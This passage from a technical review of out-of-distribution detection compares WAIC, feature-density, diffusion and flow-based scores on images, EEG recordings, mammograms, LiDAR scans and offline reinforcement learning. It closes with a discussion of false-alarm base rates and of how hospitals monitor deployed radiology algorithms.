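A low WAIC marks an input as unfamiliar. Suppose three models give a familiar image log densities of −99, −100 and −101, and an unfamiliar one −70, −80 and −90. The unfamiliar image has the higher average, −80, but subtracting its variance of 66.7 gives a WAIC of −146.7, compared with −100.7 for the familiar image.

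The table shows AUROCs for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. The last column uses the distance between an image's latent vector and the shell of radius 55.4 where typical samples should lie.

| Unfamiliar data | One model's likelihood | WAIC | Distance from the typical shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.744 |
| CelebA faces | 0.756 | 0.997 | 0.229 |
| ImageNet, shrunk | 0.938 | 0.956 | 0.123 |
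| CIFAR-10, flipped vertically | 0.506 | 0.504 | 0.440 |

The paper's title refers to a puzzle about these results. When Choi and colleagues fitted an ensemble to samples from a bell curve, WAIC was highest at the centre, where the density is also highest. If house numbers had high likelihood only because they lay inside the typical shell, WAIC should have missed them. But in the Glow models, even CIFAR-10 images did not lie on that shell. Average distances from the centre ranged from 42 to 54 across the data sets, and varied more between models for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10.

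This is evidence for estimation error, because five exact models of the same distribution would agree everywhere and the variance would be zero. It also fits Nalisnick and colleagues' finding that averaging five Glow models barely changed the likelihood gap, since averaging discards the disagreement that WAIC uses.

WAIC helped less in other tests. For variational autoencoders trained on clothing and tested on digits, it raised the AUROC from 0.423 to 0.766. In credit card fraud detection, an ensemble trained only on normal transactions reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.946 for a single model. A classifier trained on examples of fraud reached 0.991.

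Choi and colleagues also trained ensembles of GANs and used the variance of the discriminators' outputs to detect unfamiliar images. A discriminator's output is largely arbitrary on inputs unlike both the real and the generated data, so the outputs of several discriminators are likely to differ there. The ensembles detected unfamiliar images far better than single GANs did, but not better than WAIC.

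### Epistemic uncertainty in diffusion models

Training several large diffusion models takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually vary the weights of a single model. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) describes two ways to do this. BayesDiff fits a bell curve around the trained weights of the last layer and carries the resulting variance through the denoising steps, which gives an uncertainty for each pixel. HyperDiff trains another network to produce many plausible sets of weights. It treats variation between sets as epistemic uncertainty and variation among images generated with the same set as aleatoric uncertainty.

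*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) objects that BayesDiff's last-layer approximation loses much of the effect of the weights and mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) instead measures the variance between versions of the network with different parts switched off, on the hypothesis that low-quality images often arise where this variance is high.

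These methods mostly aim to find faults in images that the model generates, so their success wouldn't show that they can detect unfamiliar images from a camera. DUO does detect unfamiliar images, but it responds to uncertainty about which clean image produced a noisy one, which would remain even with unlimited training data.

### More data, less epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can't define what is OOD, because it shrinks as data accumulate. With unlimited in-distribution data, a Bayesian model would become certain of its weights and have no epistemic uncertainty about any input. But an airplane would still be OOD for a classifier trained on cats and dogs.

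They tested this by training a new last layer on features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the uncertainty in the layer's weights with a bell curve. As they added training data, this uncertainty shrank and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with fixed weights.

Suppose a model fits y = θx to N examples, where the inputs and the noise both have variance 1. Uncertainty about θ then gives its prediction at x a standard deviation of about |x| / √N.

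| Examples | Uncertainty at x = 1 | Uncertainty at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag x = 10 with 100 examples but miss it with a million. Epistemic uncertainty at x = 10 would still be ten times that at x = 1, so ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty alone would give the same order and the same AUROC. Li and colleagues illustrate their experiment with the highest class probability, which mixes epistemic uncertainty with ambiguity. As epistemic uncertainty shrinks, ambiguity has more influence on such a score.

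The argument also applies best to simple models. A single layer on fixed features has few weights, and enough data will determine them. Large networks can agree on every ordinary input and still disagree elsewhere, so an ensemble might keep detecting unfamiliar inputs no matter how much ordinary data it trains on. The objection to the definition still holds, because whether an airplane is OOD doesn't depend on how many cats and dogs a classifier has trained on.

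### Density in a classifier's features

Another group of methods uses the density of a classifier's internal features as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, turn this density into an imaginary number of training examples. An encoder maps the input to a short latent vector z, and a normalizing flow for each class c gives the density p(z | c). If the class has N_c training examples, its pseudo-count and predicted probability are

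β_c = N_c × p(z | c) and (1 + β_c) / Σₖ (1 + βₖ).

The added 1 makes the prediction uniform when there is no evidence. The table uses invented densities for two classes, the digits 0 and 6, with 1,000 training examples each.

| Input | Density under 0 and 6 | Pseudo-counts | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 0 | 0.05 and 0 | 50 and 0 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| Could be either digit | 0.05 and 0.05 | 50 and 50 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
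| Picture of a shoe | 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The ambiguous digit and the shoe get the same prediction but different pseudo-counts. Unlike a density alone, pseudo-counts also depend on the size of the training set, which leaves the method open to Li and colleagues' objection. If the training set had a billion examples of each digit, the shoe would have pseudo-counts of 1,000, and the method would treat it as very familiar.

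Charpentier and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. This depends on the mix of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, so it can't be compared with an AUROC. On Sensorless Drive, a table with 49 columns, they left two classes out of training and treated them as unfamiliar. The pseudo-counts scored 0.887, compared with 0.506 for an ensemble. Removing the flows lowered their score to 0.312.

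With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the Posterior Network's pseudo-counts scored 0.777 and dropout scored 0.536. The network's highest class probability scored slightly higher than its pseudo-counts, at 0.802. It also separated correct predictions from mistakes on CIFAR-10 slightly better, scoring 0.978 compared with 0.973. The pseudo-counts therefore added little on these images, either for detecting house numbers or for predicting errors.

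Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, does not change the classifier's predictions. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the combined density of these Gaussians to measure epistemic uncertainty. It uses the entropy of the softmax output to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The November 2026 paper on *probly*, a library of uncertainty methods, still includes it.

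Feature density fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as ordinary ones, a problem called feature collapse. To prevent this, Mukhoti and colleagues use a network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and limit how much each layer can stretch its input. Together these encourage

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂),

where f gives the features, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. Inputs that are far apart should then have features that are far apart. The table compares AUROCs. The ensembles had five networks in the CIFAR-10 tests and three in the ImageNet test.

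| Ordinary data | Unfamiliar data | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |

A single network with a density fitted to its features roughly matches an ensemble on the CIFAR-10 tests, with a fraction of the computation. It outperforms the other methods on ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult unfamiliar images, but still detects them poorly. Its AUROC there rose to 0.632 with a wider network and was only 0.517 with VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

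The method is more useful when many ordinary inputs are ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues had a program choose which digits people should label for training, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels when the program chose digits with low feature density, but never got above about 50% when it chose digits with high softmax entropy, because it kept selecting ambiguous ones.

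Feature density avoids the problem of shrinking uncertainty, because more photographs of cats and dogs don't raise the true density at an airplane. But the features may not capture the difference that matters. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and distance from the training features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The limits on stretching would probably not solve this, since they preserve pixel distances between images, and a photograph of a dog can be closer in pixels to one of a cat than two photographs of cats are to each other.

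Li and colleagues also used unfamiliar images to find the most informative directions in the features of four ImageNet classifiers. Keeping only those directions raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. However, the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection of others worse, so an engineer would need to know what kind of unfamiliar images to expect before choosing directions.

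## Tests in medicine, driving and control

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) uses the same medical recordings to test both how well OOD scores detect unfamiliar inputs and whether acting on the scores prevents wrong answers.

### Brain recordings with known faults

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk used two hospital collections of EEGs. TUAB covers more than 2,300 people, and neurologists labelled each recording normal or abnormal. CAUEEG covers 1,122 people whom neurologists classed as normal or as having mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Bomatter and Gouk cut the recordings into two-second segments with 19 channels, each measured 100 times per second, so a segment has 3,800 values, somewhat more than a small colour photograph.

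They trained two networks on each collection, an ordinary classifier to predict the neurologists' label and a generative model that learned without labels by flow matching. In this method, the network receives a random mixture of a real segment and noise, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the segment. The result is a continuous normalizing flow, which gives a likelihood.

The researchers then altered the test segments in five ways that could happen in a clinic. Resampling raises the number of measurements per second, but the networks still process the signal as if there were 100. At 200, a rhythm of 10 cycles per second therefore looks like one of 5. Shuffling swaps some of the channels, as if a technician had plugged electrodes into the wrong sockets. Re-referencing measures the voltages against a different point on the head, and two filters remove slow or fast activity.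 Every altered segment has an unaltered copy in the other group, so the groups differ only in the alteration. The table gives the AUROCs for TUAB.

| Alteration | Setting | Highest class probability | Classifier energy | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 125 per second | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
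| | 150 per second | 0.457 | 0.479 | 0.275 | 0.646 | 0.647 | 0.981 |
| | 200 per second | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Shuffled channels | 10% | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| | 50% | 0.553 | 0.431 | 0.793 | 0.682 | 0.711 | 0.924 |
| | 100% | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| New reference | Top of the head | 0.517 | 0.435 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
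| | Both temples | 0.587 | 0.513 | 0.927 | 0.896 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| | Neighbouring electrode | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Slow activity removed | Below 2 Hz | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| | Below 4 Hz | 0.531 | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.749 |
| | Below 8 Hz | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Fast activity removed | Above 45 Hz | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
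| | Above 30 Hz | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.246 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.986 |
| | Above 15 Hz | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

The classifier's scores are mostly close to chance, and more severe alterations don't reliably improve them. As with photographs, plain likelihood can be higher for altered inputs than for ordinary ones. Removing fast activity makes a signal smoother, and after the strongest filtering, almost every altered segment had a higher likelihood than the ordinary ones. Segments with completely flat channels had the highest likelihoods.

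Signal in the Noise, which tests whether a latent vector looks like random noise, ranks first in every row, but it had trouble when only the slowest activity was missing. On CAUEEG, the results for the strongest settings show that it no longer ranked first everywhere. Bomatter and Gouk also helped to develop this method, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

| Alteration (CAUEEG) | Highest class probability | Classifier energy | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
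|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, 200 per second | 0.470 | 0.531 | 0.056 | 0.906 | 0.965 | 0.992 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.408 | 0.483 | 0.879 | 0.819 | 0.982 | 0.968 |
| Neighbouring electrode as reference | 0.426 | 0.439 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Activity below 8 Hz removed | 0.518 | 0.792 | 0.291 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.899 |
| Activity above 15 Hz removed | 0.557 | 0.564 | 0.007 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

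A density fitted to the classifier's internal features was more useful than the classifier's outputs, but its performance varied widely. On TUAB, its AUROC was 0.851 when the EEG reference moved to the top of the head and 0.285 when activity below 8 Hz was missing.

### Which scores predict a wrong diagnosis

Bomatter and Gouk tested whether these scores prevent errors by letting the TUAB classifier decline to answer. One check used Signal in the Noise, with a threshold meant to reject 1% of ordinary segments. The other converted the highest class probability into an estimated chance that the classifier was right, and rejected segments below 60%. The mixed test contains equal numbers of ordinary segments and segments resampled to 200 measurements per second. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

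| Check | Ordinary segments answered | Accuracy | Mixed segments answered | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 2,000 mixed segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 650 |
| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% | 191 |
| Highest class probability | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% | 548 |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% | 139 |

Accuracy on the resampled segments alone works out to about 54.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Signal in the Noise rejected about 99.5% of these segments. The confidence check accepted about 90% of them, slightly more than the 88% of ordinary segments it accepted, so it gave almost no protection against this fault.

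On ordinary segments, the confidence check was more useful. Accuracy was only about 56% on the segments it rejected, whereas Signal in the Noise rejected few ordinary segments and barely changed the accuracy. The two checks predict different kinds of mistakes, so combining them helps. The confidence check still misses some mistakes, because accuracy dropped again among the segments with the very highest confidence.

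The results for dementia diagnosis on CAUEEG followed the same general pattern, but some alterations did less harm. Signal in the Noise detected the removal of fast activity almost perfectly, even though this was one of the less harmful alterations. A monitor would therefore reject many segments that the classifier could still have diagnosed correctly.

A smaller experiment shows this with real differences between people. Nine volunteers imagined moving their left or right hand, and the researchers trained their models on the first volunteer only. Signal in the Noise clearly separated that person's later session from the other eight people's. The classifier was much less accurate on six of the eight than on the first volunteer, but more accurate on the other two. Those two were the least suspicious by highest class probability, and a volunteer on whom the classifier did worse than chance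 also scored as fairly unsuspicious.

### Anomaly scores on medical images

In *MammoDiff*, Nasayreh, Osman and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion model on mammograms from King Hussein Cancer Center in Jordan. Their method turns a mammogram into noise, then removes the noise while a separate classifier steers the image towards looking healthy. The score is the average difference between the original and the result. In principle, the process should change a tumour a lot and leave healthy tissue almost unchanged.

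With a threshold chosen on other images, the method raised false alarms on 39 of 151 normal mammograms (26%) and missed 61 of 153 cancers (40%). Its AUROC was 0.725. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels reached 0.810, raised false alarms on 15% of normal images and missed 31% of cancers. The method may have performed poorly partly because the steering changed healthy images too. The guiding classifier rated 87% of normal mammograms as healthier after steering, compared with 95% of cancers. Nasayreh and colleagues say that the method isn't fit for clinical use. Their models had also trained on cancers, so the experiment tested disease detection rather than recognition of unfamiliar inputs.

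Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, come closer to the second task. Their method adds noise to an image in five steps and records the diffusion model's estimate of the slope of the log density at each step. The score combines the size of these slopes with how much they change between steps. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six medical collections.

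| Score | New classes from the same collection | Images from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under Glow | 0.563 | 0.354 |
| Diffusion reconstruction error | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| Diffusion trajectory | 0.833 | 0.937 |

The likelihood reversal also occurs in medicine, where Glow did worse than guessing on images from other collections. The best method's success does not come from the density of the ordinary images. For colour pictures, Abdi and colleagues used a single diffusion model trained on tissue slides. On blood cells it scored 0.896, slightly more than the 0.886 of a model trained on blood cells. They give no false-alarm rates, so a hospital couldn't tell from these figures how many ordinary scans the method would flag.

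*Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* reports an almost perfect AUROC for distinguishing lymph-node slides with metastatic cancer from slides with lymphoma. The slides come from two collections, so differences in preparation or scanning might account for some of that score.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Half the segments in the mixed EEG test were faulty, and half the mammograms in the mammogram test showed cancer. Such inputs would be much rarer in most working systems. In the earlier example with 1 OOD input in 1,000 and 95% detection, cutting the false-positive rate from 20% to 5% still leaves 4,995 false alarms for every 95 correct flags, so only about 2% of the flags are correct.

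In general, if a fraction π of inputs are OOD, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| OOD inputs | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |

The detection rate is 95% throughout. Even for the EEG monitor, with a detection rate of about 99.5% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, only 6% of flagged segments would be faulty if 1 segment in 1,000 were faulty overall.

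The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common anomalies are. *Anomaly detection as a tool for identifying cases of interest* describes an autoencoder that scored 3,342 post-mortem toxicology cases, 22% of which were intoxications. It flagged 59% of the intoxications and 9% of the other cases, so 65% of its flags were correct. If only 1 case in 1,000 were an intoxication, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

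Some faults affect many inputs in a row, which makes them easier to catch. A 20-minute EEG has 600 segments. The monitor would flag about 9 in an ordinary recording and about 597 in one with the wrong sampling rate, so counting flags over the whole recording would easily distinguish the two. This assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across patients. They may be concentrated in a few patients whose brain activity is unusual but whose recordings the classifier handles well.

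### Obstacles in LiDAR scans

A LiDAR sensor on a car measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give each point a score for how likely it is to belong to an unexpected object. Their network has K outputs for the known classes and K extra outputs for outliers, and the score is

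ΔE(x) = log(sum of exp fᵢ(x) over the outlier outputs / sum of exp fᵢ(x) over the known classes).

Adding the same amount to every output doesn't change this ratio, so the ratio avoids the arbitrary shift that affects an ordinary classifier's energy. But the network needs examples of outliers, which the researchers make artificially with a procedure called Point Raise. It picks a patch of road, pulls its points together towards the sensor and lifts them, leaving a lump on the road.

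If ordinary points have density p and the artificial lumps have density q, the training loss at any location is lowest when

ΔE = log(ωq / p),

where ω is the extra weight on outliers, set to 100. The score is thus a likelihood ratio with an explicit guess about what obstacles look like. The guess matters a great deal. On validation data, the AUROC was 0.979 with the artificial lumps and 0.902 when the network used unlabelled points as its outliers.

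The test data include both hazards met in traffic and objects that people placed on purpose, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. The table also gives average precision, which is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient.

| Data | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| STU road hazards, validation | 0.979 | 9.6% | 0.107 |
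| STU road hazards, test | 0.963 | 21.7% | 0.102 |
| SemanticKITTI, two left-out classes | 0.968 | 18.7% | 0.673 |

The last two rows have nearly equal AUROCs, but their average precision differs by a factor of more than six. The likely reason is the base rate, since a scan in the hazard data may contain only a handful of obstacle points. At the 95% setting, a scan with 100,000 ordinary points would have about 21,700 false alarms. Grouping neighbouring points into objects removes some of these, but Li, Xiang and colleagues still report problems at object edges and sharply curved surfaces.

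A camera-based monitor's results on one benchmark are a poor guide to its results on another. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) combines a flow-based energy with a network trained on road scenes that had objects from other photographs pasted into them. With the threshold set to detect 95% of anomalies, the false-positive rate was 0.1% on one set of road obstacles, 6.9% on a set of more varied anomalies and 18.5% on a third collection. Neither driving study measures whether a car that acted on the flags would brake or steer more safely.

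### Stopping simulated movements at high energy

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed set of recordings, with no new trials. The controller can also train on rollouts, which are sequences simulated by a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Rollouts can drift into situations the recordings don't cover. The model's predictions go wrong there, and the controller may learn to pursue rewards that don't exist.

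In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an energy E(s, a, s′) that should be low when state s′ plausibly follows action a in state s. Training contrasts each recorded next state with 20 false ones. They make the false states realistic by compressing a real one with an autoencoder, adding noise to its code and running Langevin steps. In a rollout, the model searches for a next state with low energy. If the final energy is above a threshold, the rollout stops and the controller receives no reward for later steps.

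On held-out data from one simulated task, a running two-legged robot, the energy correlated with the size of the prediction error at r = 0.79. The test mixed ordinary transitions with ones to which the researchers had added noise, and that mixture could produce much of the correlation by itself. If half the transitions were noisy, and noise raised both the energy and the error by 3.9 standard deviations, the overall correlation would be 0.79 even if energy and error were unrelated within each half. The result therefore supports using energy to spot corrupted transitions, but doesn't show that energy can tell good predictions from bad ones among ordinary transitions.

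The controllers' final performance is more direct evidence. The table shows their returns on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

| Task | Full method | Without the energy cut-off | Without the disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

The cut-off improved all three results, by about 7 points on average, compared with about 29 points for a penalty on actions whose estimated value differed between five separately trained models. Stopping when the energy is high evidently misses many harmful errors, and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty detects more of them.

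The best threshold also varied from −10 to 5 across twelve tasks. Fang and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile of the energies in the training data as a default. If each ordinary step had an independent 5% chance of exceeding that threshold, 23% of ordinary five-step rollouts would be interrupted. That matters little in a simulation, where it is easy to run another rollout, but a real robot that stopped so often would be hard to use.

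### Monitors in working hospitals

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The monitors count runs and failures, and send an alert when a new scanner model appears or when a scan setting or patient characteristic leaves the range seen before. They don't estimate a density from the images. Weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped receiving images, one of them because someone had changed the description of a type of scan. A density model couldn't have detected this, because it would have had no images to score.

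A trial with chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts came closer to Bishop's check. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) computed features with a pretrained network and flagged images whose features were far from the average. This amounts to fitting a single bell curve and flagging low density. Few images were flagged, and most of those had quality problems that staff could correct. But this was a simulation on old X-rays, and the researchers didn't check whether the diagnostic software made more mistakes on the flagged images. They could report the input monitoring for only one site, because the system had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days.

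None of these studies reports how often a generative monitor in daily use in a hospital, car or robot raised a correct alarm or prevented an error. Cook and colleagues write that few articles, if any, describe practical experience with monitoring radiology algorithms by any method.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which discusses British plans to let software report some X-rays on its own, notes that rules for medical AI call for monitoring after deployment. It warns that waiting for reports of harm probably isn't enough, because staff report few incidents with medical devices, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the software labels normal. Such an audit can reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, but it is much less suited to catching individual inputs outside the conditions a device was approved for. If 100 of 100,000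 X-rays were of that kind and the software labelled them all normal, re-reading a random 2% would find about two of them.
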